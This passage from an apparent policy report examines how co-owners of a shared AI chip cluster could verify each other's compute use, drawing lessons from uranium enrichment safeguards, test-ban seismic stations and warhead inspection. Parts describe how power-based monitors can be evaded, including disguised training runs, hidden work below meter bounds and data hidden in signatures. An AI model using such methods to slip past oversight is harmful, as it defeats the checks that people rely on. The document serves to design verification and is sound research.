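These figures are very uncertain because they rest on a single alarm, which occurred while the chip was idle. Kimpson calculates that the true rate for an idle chip could be as high as 0.6 alarms an hour. The rate for a busy chip matters more on an expensive cluster, but the test day included only 28.5 minutes of monitoring while the chip generated answers, and none while it read prompts. The monitor raised no alarm in those 28.5 minutes, which is still compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or 6,300 an hour for 1,000 chips.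 Alarms on a real cluster might also not be independent, since a software update could change the current of every chip at once.

Readings pooled from many chips might behave differently. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole facility. When many chips train one model, they calculate at the same time and then exchange results, usually about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In the simulation, a program that followed this rhythm as it sped up or slowed down detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

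The program still caught at least 87 per cent of runs over a day when they used the most effective of eight disguises, with about one false alarm per 1,000 days of observation. In small training experiments, that disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to reach the same result.

A single meter would be far easier to install and guard than 10,000 probes. But the power data were simulated, and other work whose power use has a similar rhythm is falsely detected as training. The method is also meant for a site that has declared no large training run. In Arden, where all three owners train models legitimately, the meter would detect training much of the time without showing whether anyone had declared it.

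### Adding up the work

Baker and colleagues describe three ways they would use their sensor layer, which measures power, temperature and electromagnetic signals, for compute accounting.

| Method | Estimate of total use | Share explained by declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient use | Count the hours in which chips were active | Divide the declared operations by the number an efficient chip performs in an hour |
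| Estimate operations | Convert power readings into a number of operations | Compare the total with the declared operations, allowing for some repeated calculations |
| Match patterns | Count the hours in which chips were active | Count the hours whose readings fit a declared workload |

The first method needs only a rough measurement, but it can make an honest owner look guilty. Suppose a chip's top speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second and Breland's run reaches 40 per cent of it. The run performs 7.2 × 10²³ operations in 500,000 chip-hours. If the partners think a competent team would reach 50 per cent, they will expect the declared work to take only 400,000 chip-hours. Breland then has to account for the other 100,000, although it hid nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest helping owners run their programs more efficiently, but this would mean sharing technology with a rival.

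The second method has to estimate the number of operations from the chip's power draw, but the energy needed for each operation depends on the program, the data and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss on an Nvidia A100, assuming the partners had already confirmed the declared work and its number format. The limit was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for work in that format, which can exceed 1 because chips calculate faster in some formats than in others. This was a cautious upper bound, but in a demonstration they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

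The limit falls to 0.059 if the partners can re-run the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and rule out some kinds of hidden work. The partners have no practical way yet to observe the clock speed independently, and the calculation covers only one chip. If the figure applied to the whole cluster in Arden, it would still allow as much hidden work as 590 chips could do.

Estimates can be much more accurate when nobody is trying to distort them. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a project supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, used power and memory readings from a small hobbyist computer to estimate the number of operations in simulated training runs. The estimates were off by 4.5 per cent on average. The project did not test runs designed to distort the estimates.

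Kimpson's experiment with the H200 is closest to the third method. It suggests that readings from one chip can distinguish a few known workloads from everything else. This is a first step toward the accounting, but it doesn't measure how much work each workload involved. Baker and colleagues also warn that someone might pack a declared workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping its expected pattern, and they call for research into whether this is possible.

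Baker and colleagues note that precise measurements could require redesigning servers to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Either way, the layer is best suited to agreements that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared work.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. When the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. It also flagged a training program that discarded every change to the weights and so never improved a model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

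Partners also can't tell from the current which model a chip trained, what data it used or which co-owner submitted the job. They would still need a training log to identify the model. Kimpson didn't test whether the current can distinguish one training run from another. Arden's partners would often need to make that distinction, because Breland's weather model and a forbidden model might produce much the same pattern.

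Each new workload on the cluster would need its own reference recordings, and Kimpson did not study how the cost of making them would grow. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors read the code while recording, which Breland might refuse to allow. The probes could also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered models' designs and weights, and even users' text, from physical signals. Baker and colleagues would let the data centre's owner examine a random sample of the sensors for hidden functions, and would have inspectors read the measurements on site under supervision.

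Kimpson assumed that the operator could not touch the probe. On the shared cluster, Arden's technicians service the machines, so Breland and Corvia would need seals, cameras or their own staff to protect every sensor they relied on.

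## Uranium enrichment plants with shared owners and mutual inspectors

Inspectors at uranium enrichment plants must check what a plant produces without learning how its machines are designed. They rely on seals, cameras and foreign staff. Two enrichment arrangements resemble a shared cluster. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany formed a joint enterprise, Urenco, to enrich uranium. Argentina and Brazil kept separate plants but created a common agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

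Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that most reactors and all uranium bombs depend on. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The plant feeds uranium gas into a centrifuge, which spins it extremely fast. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, so the gas closer to the centre contains slightly more uranium-235. Because each centrifuge adds so little, the plant connects many of them in a cascade, where each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, whereas weapon-grade uranium is usually enriched to at least 90 per cent, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Centrifuges can produce both, so other states want to check what the plant produces. But an inspector who learned how the centrifuge works could help another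 country build a secret plant, so the owner has to hide the design from inspectors.

### Urenco's three owners

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each government the right to an equal stake in the joint enterprises. Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament, describes how the governments planned to divide the work. One enterprise, headquartered in Britain, would own and run plants at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. Another, headquartered in Germany, would design and build them. Each partner would therefore host something the others needed, whereas Arden hosts the whole cluster.

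A Joint Committee supervises the enterprises, which must follow its directives. The committee settles questions about inspections and secrecy, approves the sites of major installations, and decides whether technology or equipment may leave the three countries. Each government has one vote, and all decisions must be unanimous. Forethought's plan for a joint AI project would instead give one member a majority.

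The treaty also bars the partners from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint enterprises, and may go ahead alone only if they have not accepted within four months. A similar clause for the cluster would require Breland to offer its partners any large commercial training project before running it elsewhere. Undeclared commercial work on a secret cluster would then be a breach of contract, although the clause could not reveal that the cluster existed.

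After the treaty's first ten years, a partner may leave with one year's notice. The rules on peaceful use, inspection and secrecy then stay in force until the governments agree on how to continue them. These rules still matter because a departing partner keeps what it has learned, as Breland would if it left the cluster. Disputes can go to an arbitration panel, but any partner can block this by objecting on security grounds, so the most sensitive disputes may never reach the panel.

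### Limited visits without warning

The IAEA has to detect three types of misuse at an enrichment plant. The operator might divert declared uranium, enrich undeclared uranium, or enrich uranium beyond the declared limit. On the cluster, the rough equivalents would be copying a declared model, running an undeclared workload, and training a model beyond an agreed limit.

Inspectors can learn a good deal by weighing and sampling the uranium that enters and leaves a plant. To detect the other types of misuse reliably, they also want access to the cascades, where the secret machines are. Disagreements over matters such as this access delayed a standard inspection procedure for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), which draws on documents released by the American, British and German governments.

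In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the Urenco partners, the United States, Japan and Australia) began working with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, on how to inspect centrifuge plants. After two and a half years, they chose what Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, calls "limited-frequency unannounced access". IAEA inspectors may enter the cascade area without warning, but only a limited number of times. Limiting the visits reduces what inspectors can learn about the design and how much they disrupt the plant, and the lack of warning gives the operator little time to hide anything. The compromise was meant for plants that already existed or were firmly planned. Much larger plants could enrich more uranium and would contain more sensitive information, so researchers later called for a separate study of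 them.

Surprise visits to the machine hall in Arden could likewise turn up undeclared chips or cables, but they would reveal less about what the cluster is doing. Inspectors can learn something about what a cascade can produce from the pipes between its centrifuges, but a rack of chips looks the same whichever model it is training.

The talks also strained the partnership. Walker reports that the three Urenco governments struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would settle the inspection terms for the Almelo plant alone. Arden's partners could face the same risk, because a host that wants to satisfy outside inspectors may offer them access that exposes the other owners' secrets. Walker accepts that joint ownership arguably slowed the agreement, but he finds it more convincing that the partnership and the limited visits together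 did more to curb the spread of nuclear weapons than a separate Dutch deal would have.

### Machines that the buyer may not open

The partners later allowed plants in the United States and France to use their centrifuges, under treaties signed in 1992 and 2005. According to the French treaty, published by the UK government, the company Areva intended to use Urenco's process for purposes other than making weapon-grade uranium for weapons. Areva and Urenco also formed a joint venture to develop centrifuges. The American and French plants receive the machines as "black boxes", which the operator runs without access to their design.

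Co-owners of a cluster would also buy equipment without seeing its full design, since Nvidia keeps most of its chip designs closed. The operator of an enrichment plant can still weigh and test the uranium with its own instruments without knowing what is inside the centrifuge. An AI chip, however, produces its own attestation, so an owner who doubts the chip needs other evidence, such as the results of re-running the computation on different hardware.

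Urenco's secrecy failed early. In the first half of the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for the Dutch partner. His work included translating documents about a German centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with copied designs, which became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The three governments had agreed on common secrecy rules, but poor security at a single Dutch firm could still expose a German design.

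Urenco's German contractors had a leak too. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* describes the case of Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. German authorities wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and Brazil arrested him in 1996. Schaab, like the man in the earlier leak, had worked for a contractor. On the shared cluster, Breland would have to worry about the firms that repair Arden's machines as well as Arden's government.

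### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals, each with a covert nuclear programme. Morrison, in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, dates Brazil's secret military programme to the late 1970s and attributes it partly to fear of Argentina's progress. In 1985, after both countries had returned to civilian rule, their presidents signed a declaration that led to a joint working group on nuclear policy.

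A participant quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC* recalls that Argentina and Brazil originally planned to have their nuclear commissions inspect each other's country, without creating a new agency. In January 1991, the two countries exchanged lists of their facilities and nuclear material and began provisional inspections. They signed the agreement that created ABACC that July. Co-owners of a cluster could likewise exchange lists and begin trial visits while their lawyers are still negotiating.

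To keep the results impartial, ABACC sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine facilities and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. Inspectors collect instructions, equipment and metal seals from the agency, visit the facility, always accompanied by its operator, and write a report when they return. The IAEA takes part under an agreement it signed with the two countries in December 1991. Two members from each country sit on ABACC's governing commission, and an Argentine and a Brazilian take turns as its secretary and deputy secretary. In 2025, ABACC had 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras to monitor 75 facilities, and it carried out 119 inspections.

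The arrangement is fairly cheap. ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004) gives a budget of up to $3.05 million for 2005, not counting the IAEA's own spending. That is about 1 per cent of what the chips in Arden would cost. According to its *Annual Report 2005* (2005), ABACC carried out 114 inspections that year, which took 453 inspector-days in the field. Six were unannounced visits to two smaller enrichment facilities in Brazil. ABACC initiated one of these visits, the IAEA initiated three, and they initiated two jointly.

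Either agency can act without the other, which is useful. A neighbour has good reason to look for violations, but other countries may suspect that two neighbours would protect each other, and the IAEA's presence helps reduce that suspicion. In the joint cluster, Corvia could play a similar role when Arden and Breland inspect each other, unless it had sided with one of them.

Secrets are at greater risk when neighbours inspect each other, because the neighbour with the most reason to look for a violation may also have the most reason to copy what it sees. An engineer from Corvia might inspect Breland's training run more thoroughly than anyone else would, but might also be the person Breland least wants to see its code.

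### The screened centrifuges at Resende

In early 2004, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of a new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Morrison reports that panels hid the centrifuges' rotors and casings. The Brazilian navy had developed the machines, and officials said they were 25 per cent more efficient than existing ones. The officials argued that inspectors could check for missing uranium without seeing the centrifuges, and that Brazil had hidden earlier machines without consequences.

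Critics replied that the earlier machines belonged to a small pilot plant, whereas a commercial plant would enrich so much uranium that a diversion might go unnoticed. They also warned that Iran might demand the same concession. The Wisconsin Project suspected that Brazil mainly wanted to hide where its centrifuges came from. It cited evidence that Schaab and other experts had helped Brazil, and suggested that inspectors might recognise Urenco's design. Brazilian officials insisted that the technology was their own. The dispute was difficult partly because a panel that protects a legitimate secret can also hide stolen technology.

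ABACC, an agency half run by Argentina, accepted an inspection plan for Resende in September 2003, before the IAEA was satisfied. Dos Santos (2005) explains in *Statement of ABACC at the 49th General Conference* that an early version relied on permanently monitoring the plant's perimeter. The later version followed the principle of the 1980s compromise, with additional surveillance and containment at selected points. In April 2004, ABACC's commission added measures recommended by a group of specialists.

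The IAEA and Brazil settled the dispute in stages. In October 2004, Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but kept other parts behind panels, according to the Arms Control Association. In November, IAEA and ABACC inspectors tested a way to check the first cascade's design from photographs, without seeing the centrifuges. They approved it, and ABACC reports that it allowed a satisfactory first check. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was confident that the arrangement would permit "credible inspections" and protect commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). The full terms are confidential, but Morrison cites reports that Brazil made the panels smaller and accepted closer checks where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

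Inspectors installed cameras at the plant in April 2005 and verified the first inventory in September, when routine operation began. They set up a room there to review the camera images securely, and rehearsed an unannounced inspection in December. ABACC and the IAEA had also watched workers pour concrete for a future section of the plant. In May 2006, an IAEA spokesperson said the agreed measures would meet the agency's requirements, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN to monitor Brazil uranium-enrichment plant* (2006).

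The settlement was possible because the parties could largely separate the secret from the evidence. Brazil wanted to hide the centrifuge, and inspectors could learn what they needed from the pipes, the gas flow and the uranium. In Breland's training run, the code, data and weights are both the secret and the best evidence of what happened. Photographs of the machines would not help, so Breland's partners would need something like a secure enclave or a trusted cluster to examine the evidence for them.

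### Five missing kilograms

Cameras and visits supplement the basic method of nuclear inspection, which is to compare how much material a plant should have with how much it has. For any period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the month with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should end the month with 1,020 kg. If it has only 1,015 kg, 5 kg are unaccounted for.

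Whether this matters depends on how accurate the measurements are. If each of the four figures has a typical error of 0.3 per cent and the errors are independent, the typical error of the balance is

√(3² + 1.5² + 1.44² + 3.045²) ≈ 4.8 kg

An honest plant would then be off by at least 5 kg, in either direction, in about 29 per cent of its balances. With errors of 0.1 per cent, the typical error in a balance falls to 1.6 kg. A discrepancy of at least 5 kg would then occur by chance only about once in 600 balances, so inspectors would have good reason to investigate.

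Repeated balances can reveal small but regular losses. If 5 kg went missing every month, the total after a year would be 60 kg. The typical error over the year would be only about 8.6 kg, even with the less accurate measurements, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock and errors in measuring it cancel out. This works only if the errors are random. A scale that always read receipts 1 per cent too high would make 5 kg seem to disappear every month even if nobody had taken anything.

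The level of enrichment also matters, because a plant could account for every kilogram of uranium and still have enriched some of it too far. Five kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent contain 200 grams of uranium-235, while the same amount of 90 per cent material contains 4.5 kg. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. To check enrichment, inspectors take samples, including swipes from surfaces in the plant, which can pick up tiny traces of uranium.

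Compute accounting applies the same method to chip-hours. A balance of uranium or chip-hours doesn't show what the plant or cluster produced, so Arden's partners need training logs for the same reason inspectors need samples.

Inspectors who doubt the closing figure of 1,015 kg can weigh the uranium again, but chip-hours leave no stock to measure. Nobody can measure now how the chips were used during an hour last March, so the partners have to rely on records made at the time. If those records come from Arden's computers and an entry is false, a second inspection may only find the same false entry.

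The analogy fails completely for model weights because copying them leaves nothing missing for material accounting to detect, just as Khan's copying left the centrifuge drawings in place.

### What staff might report

People who work at a site may know about violations that no instrument detects. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes that would encourage staff to report violations through a confidential channel, used only for breaches of the agreed rules. An engineer in Arden could then tell Breland and Corvia about an undeclared workload, or about a secret cluster elsewhere that measurements at the shared site would miss.

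If 20 people know about a violation and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If only three people know, it falls to 14 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government that plans a violation will choose loyal people and may threaten anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state. A hidden job on an existing cluster might need far fewer people than a hidden enrichment plant, which needs people to build, supply and operate it.

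A reporting channel can also leak secrets. The engineer who reports an undeclared run may know how Breland trains its models, and a false report could give a partner an excuse to demand access. Keeping reports confidential and limiting them to violations reduces these risks, but the owners would still have to agree on who receives the reports and how to check them.

Even if no one volunteers information, inspectors could question several of Arden's technicians separately about the same week and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues say better lie-detection technology might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. They also doubt how well interviews would work against people who can lie without being caught. Honest technicians may also contradict each other because they forget details or know only part of what happened.

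Insiders may not speak about a weapons programme until years later, and their accounts may conflict, as happened in Brazil. According to Morrison, José Sarney, president from 1985 to 1990, said on television in August 2005 that the country's military rulers had tried to build a nuclear bomb and that he had ended the programme when he took office. Weeks later, a former head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission confirmed that the programme had existed but said the military had continued it until 1990.

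## Treaty monitoring stations on another state's soil

A state that wants to detect a rival's underground nuclear tests needs instruments that run all the time. An explosion is over almost at once, so inspectors can't go back and measure it again, as they can with uranium at an enrichment plant. The rival's own territory is a good place for the instruments, but the rival can interfere with them there.

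Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, faced this problem in the early 1970s when they were designing seismic stations to stand in the Soviet Union. The stations would record ground vibrations and send the readings to the United States, which could then check whether the Soviets were keeping to a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the Americans had to know that the readings came from their station and that nobody had altered them, while the Soviets had to know that the messages contained only the agreed readings. Otherwise, the Americans could have used the station to send home other information.

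### From secret codes to a chain of signatures

Military practice at the time combined authentication with secrecy. The sender added a secret string of characters to a message and encrypted both, and the receiver decrypted the result and checked for the string. A message forged without the key would have decrypted to nonsense. This method would have suited the Americans, but the Soviets would have seen only scrambled data leaving their country. According to Simmons, the seismic station was apparently the first application that needed authentication without secrecy.

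The readings therefore had to be sent in readable form, with a short code attached that a forger could not calculate. Simmons gives the example of a message that can only be "buy" or "sell". The sender and receiver secretly toss a coin twice in advance. One toss decides whether the correct code for "buy" is Hi or Lo, and the other decides the same for "sell". Someone who intercepts "buy, Hi" and wants to change it to "sell" has learned nothing about the code for "sell", and so has a 50 per cent chance of guessing it. Longer codes are harder to guess. America's central banking system used a 64-bit code for electronic transfers, which left a forger one chance in 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

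In 1972, Simmons and two colleagues designed a code of this type for the station. It was calculated from all the readings in a message and a secret key that only the Americans knew. The Soviets could read the outgoing data, but they could not tell whether the code contained anything else. The Americans would therefore hand over the key afterwards so that the Soviets could recalculate the code and check that it matched, and the station would switch to a new key. By changing keys often, the two sides could cut the Soviets' wait for each key to little more than a signal's round trip by satellite. During each wait, the Soviets would still run a greater risk of being cheated than the Americans would.

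Digital signatures, which cryptographers first discussed publicly several years later, removed the wait. The Americans would install a private key in the station's buried package, which would erase the key if anyone tampered with the package. The Soviets would receive the matching public key and could check each message before releasing it. Every message would include the station's number, the date, the time and a message number, so an old recording could not pass for a new one.

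But the Americans also knew the private key. If the station recorded a forbidden test, the Soviets could claim that the Americans had forged the record, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. This would matter if the Americans wanted to convince the United Nations, though not if they planned to respond alone, as they did in 1962, when they resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union had broken a joint moratorium. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on computer security, adds that a state could disown a genuine signature by claiming that the official responsible for the key had defected. The package therefore had to generate the keys itself after both sides had sealed it.

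Simmons and his colleagues considered building a single key from secret parts contributed by the Americans, the Soviets and an arbiter. The mathematics worked, but the parties could not all trust the equipment. They chose instead to connect three devices in a chain. Each party would build its own device, keep its private key secret and give the others its public key. The devices would sign the readings one after another, so a forger would need all three private keys. If the Soviets published their own key to cast doubt on a record, the other two signatures would still authenticate it. If the Soviets and the arbiter conspired, the Americans would still know which records were genuine, although they could no longer prove it to anyone else.

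Simmons's later paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) calls this a "complete technical solution", because each party has to trust only the part it contributed. The claim rests on the paper's assumptions that a measuring system already exists and that anyone who cheats will do so by manipulating the data. If the sensor gave false readings, all three devices would sign them. To protect the seismometers, the designers planned to put them in a steel tube in a drill hole filled with concrete, where they would probably register any attempt to reach them, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*. Inspectors would also make surprise visits.

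A plan for counting missiles exposed a further problem, which is that digital signatures can themselves carry hidden information (Simmons, 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). In 1978, the United States was considering moving its Minuteman missiles around a field of 1,000 silos so that the Soviets would not know which silos to attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether it contained a missile and sign the report, so the Soviets could count the missiles without learning where they were. But ten bits hidden in a signature would have been enough to identify the silo, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The United States never used the scheme.

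### How the test-ban network signs its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, but its monitoring organisation, the CTBTO in Vienna, already collects data from around the world. The planned network has 321 stations (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012, *CTBTO*). Of these, 170 record ground vibrations, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 collect radioactive particles or gases. Local institutions run the certified stations under contract, according to CTBTO's *international monitoring system*. The people who maintain the equipment may therefore work for the state that the station monitors.

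*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (Sandia National Laboratories, 1996) recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations, and the network now uses it. Each station keeps its private key in a device that resists and reports tampering. A 2014 Sandia presentation explains that the key pair is generated inside this device. The operator sends only the public key to the CTBTO, which issues a certificate linking it to the station. States nominate the operators, who in April 2026 could attend the CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* to learn how to generate keys, request certificates and install them.

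The main seismic stations send their readings continuously, in frames that each cover less than 30 seconds. Every sensor channel in a frame has its own signature, and in the newer format the whole frame has one too. At least 97 per cent of the data should reach Vienna within five minutes. The CTBTO also signs its commands to a station, for example to calibrate a sensor, and the station checks the signature before carrying out the command.

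Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, data may go to Vienna directly or through a national data centre. The host can therefore handle the data first, but can't change them without invalidating the signatures. The CTBTO passes the data on to authorised users. For on-site inspections, a conference poster by Mukhortova describes signatures that only chosen parties, such as the CTBTO and the inspected state, can verify.

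Other safeguards supplement the signatures. Sandia's presentation describes locked vaults with a switch that reports in the data stream when someone opens the door. Analysts also watch for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its readings with those from the rest of the network. A large explosion shakes the ground at stations in many countries, so a host that falsified one station's readings would have to explain why the others disagreed.

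Each party in Simmons's chain signs with equipment it built itself, whereas member states in the test-ban network rely on a common organisation to certify which key belongs to which station. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) warned that the data centre in Vienna could be a single point of failure.

Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe a project, begun in 1999, in which a monitoring organisation spread such trust among several people. The organisation, which they do not name, worked for governments that might not trust each other. Its system closely resembles the test-ban network, with detectors for the ground, the oceans and the air and a signature on each frame of data. Its designers considered dividing the certificate authority's signing key mathematically, so that several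 members would have to take part in issuing each certificate. Nobody had a practical way to do this with the signature method that many of the governments preferred because it could only sign data, and they did not want to help spread encryption technology.

The designers relied on procedural safeguards instead. The system issued a certificate only after several operators had requested it, and nobody could work alone on a critical part. Some devices deep underground could not produce a standard certificate request, so observers at the site recorded the devices' public keys and sent them to the key centre. Spreading the work made it more complicated, because at least six contractors around the world wrote the detailed specifications and had to reconcile different technical standards.

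These arrangements still depend on keeping the private key secret. In *Authentication Without Secrets*, Pierson and Robertson (2015) call such systems brittle, because anyone who extracts the key can produce perfect forgeries. The keys that Nvidia's AI chips use to sign their reports have the same weakness. Pierson and Robertson would prefer to recognise a device by physical features that are hard to copy, but the known methods require much more data processing.

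### A yes or no about a warhead

Both sides could read the seismic data because the data revealed no secrets. A detailed measurement of a nuclear warhead, however, would reveal its design. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors need some measurement of this kind, because the state could otherwise hand over dummies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a 1969 American study, which found that even the least intrusive demonstration in existing facilities would expose "many items of classified weapon design information".

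Arms treaties have mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers, which are larger and harder to fake, as I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* explains. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could use simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was *not* nuclear. They checked that a counter responded to a known neutron source but hardly examined it for hidden changes.

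Researchers have tried to go further with a device called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, and a computer compares the result with criteria that both states have agreed on, such as whether the container holds plutonium of the type used in weapons. The device then shows a green or a red light and nothing else. Britain and Norway, which began working together on warhead inspection in 2007, built a prototype. Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors see the measurement itself, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help such states make them.

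The barrier shifts the dispute from the warhead to the device, because both sides have to trust electronics that either could have tampered with. The inspector can't see the measurement, so they can't directly check whether the light is correct. The host fears that the device might store or transmit the measurement.

Other designs conceal the secret physically, before the radiation reaches the detector. The host places a plate of secret composition between the warhead and the detector, so the reading depends on both. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through 80 per cent of a beam and the plate lets through half of what remains, leaving 40 per cent. The inspector measures 40 per cent for a reference warhead and then for the one awaiting destruction. The match suggests the two are alike, but the inspector can't work out how much the warhead absorbed, because a different warhead behind a different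 plate could also give 40 per cent. Real designs compare many such measurements, since a single number would be easy to imitate.

According to I-Connect007, Areg Danagoulian's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has published two systems for verifying a warhead without revealing its secrets, so that inspectors have an alternative if one proves to have drawbacks. When the reading itself reveals nothing secret, the host has less to fear from the inspector's electronics. The inspector still has to know that the reference warhead is real. Kimpson pointed to the same difficulty with reference recordings of an AI chip's current.

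### Electronics that both sides can trust

In the late 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories built an unattended seismic station for use inside another country in less than 18 months, according to its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*. Building a station that a rival would trust was harder, because if one side builds the equipment, the other will suspect it has hidden functions.

*Nuclear Command and Control* describes one proposed safeguard against tampering, in which one party makes several identical devices and the other takes some of them apart. Suppose the Americans delivered ten devices and the Soviets dismantled nine at random before installing the last. If the Americans had altered one device, it would have only a 10 per cent chance of escaping inspection. The method works only if taking a device apart reveals the alteration, which is doubtful for modern chips.

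Cankaya's design for monitoring AI data centres tries to avoid chips that all parties must trust. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Testing can show that a device does what it should, but it can't rule out other behaviour under untested conditions. Cankaya adds that securing a supply chain for complex processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust the result.

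Some researchers have therefore turned to very simple or very old parts. A group at Princeton University built an information barrier using a processor from the 1970s, reasoning that its makers could hardly have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection. Such a processor can analyse a radiation measurement but could not repeat an AI chip's calculations.

Engineers also try to make tampering with unattended devices obvious. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes Sandia's principles for cameras, motion detectors and door switches that monitor a site. Each device signs its data at the source and numbers its messages, and its case destroys the private key when it detects tampering. This protects a good device from later changes, but it doesn't help if the manufacturer built in a flaw.

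### When records leave an AI cluster

Both of Simmons's conditions apply to Cankaya's design, which sends hashes of a cluster's traffic out of the building. The verifier must know that the hashes are genuine, and the prover must know that nothing else leaves with them. The prover recalculates each hash, much as the Soviets would have recalculated the code on each seismic message.

The host and the monitor could both read the seismic data, but an AI cluster's traffic contains trade secrets and users' data that the verifier must not see. This makes the task closer to inspecting a warhead, whose design must also be hidden from the inspector, than to recording an earthquake. A computer that can check an AI model's work is also far more complicated than a neutron counter, so it is even harder to trust.

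Cankaya's draft leaves open how to tell faults from cheating, and asks what AI verification could learn from inspections of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A seismometer can stop transmitting because it broke or because someone sabotaged it. The prover might also drop hashes on their way to the verifier, so Cankaya suggests that the recording devices could regularly sign a summary of all the hashes so far, which would expose any gap. The draft doesn't settle where the verifier's receiving equipment would stand or how the two sides would guard the cable to it.

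## The British-French weapons physics laboratory at Valduc

Britain and France share a laboratory at Valduc, in Burgundy, where each studies its own nuclear warheads and hides their designs from the other. The partners have agreed not to look at each other's experiments, whereas inspectors at uranium plants want to find out what another state is doing.

On 2 November 2010, Britain and France signed the treaty that created the laboratory, and it took effect on 1 September 2011. The treaty, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Treaty relating to Joint Radiographic/Hydrodynamics Facilities* (2012), covers two sites. The main one, called EPURE, is at Valduc, near Dijon, on land run by the military branch of the CEA, France's atomic energy agency. The other is a technology development centre where engineers develop X-ray machines and cameras for EPURE. It is at Aldermaston in England,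 the home of AWE, which designs and maintains Britain's warheads.

Saving money was one reason for Britain and France to share the laboratory. Marc Joulaud, who reported on the treaty for the defence committee of the French National Assembly, expected considerable savings and stressed that the two countries would not pool their arsenals or share decisions about using them (Joulaud 2011, *Avis sur le projet de loi (n° 3385)*).

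### X-rays instead of nuclear tests

In 1994, the French president told the CEA's weapons scientists to guarantee France's weapons without new nuclear tests, the CEA says in a journal issue on EPURE. Britain and France both ratified the nuclear test ban in 1998, according to CEA's *The French/UK Joint Facility EPURE*. Scientists in both countries now use computer simulations to judge whether a warhead is safe and would work, and they need laboratory measurements to check the simulations.

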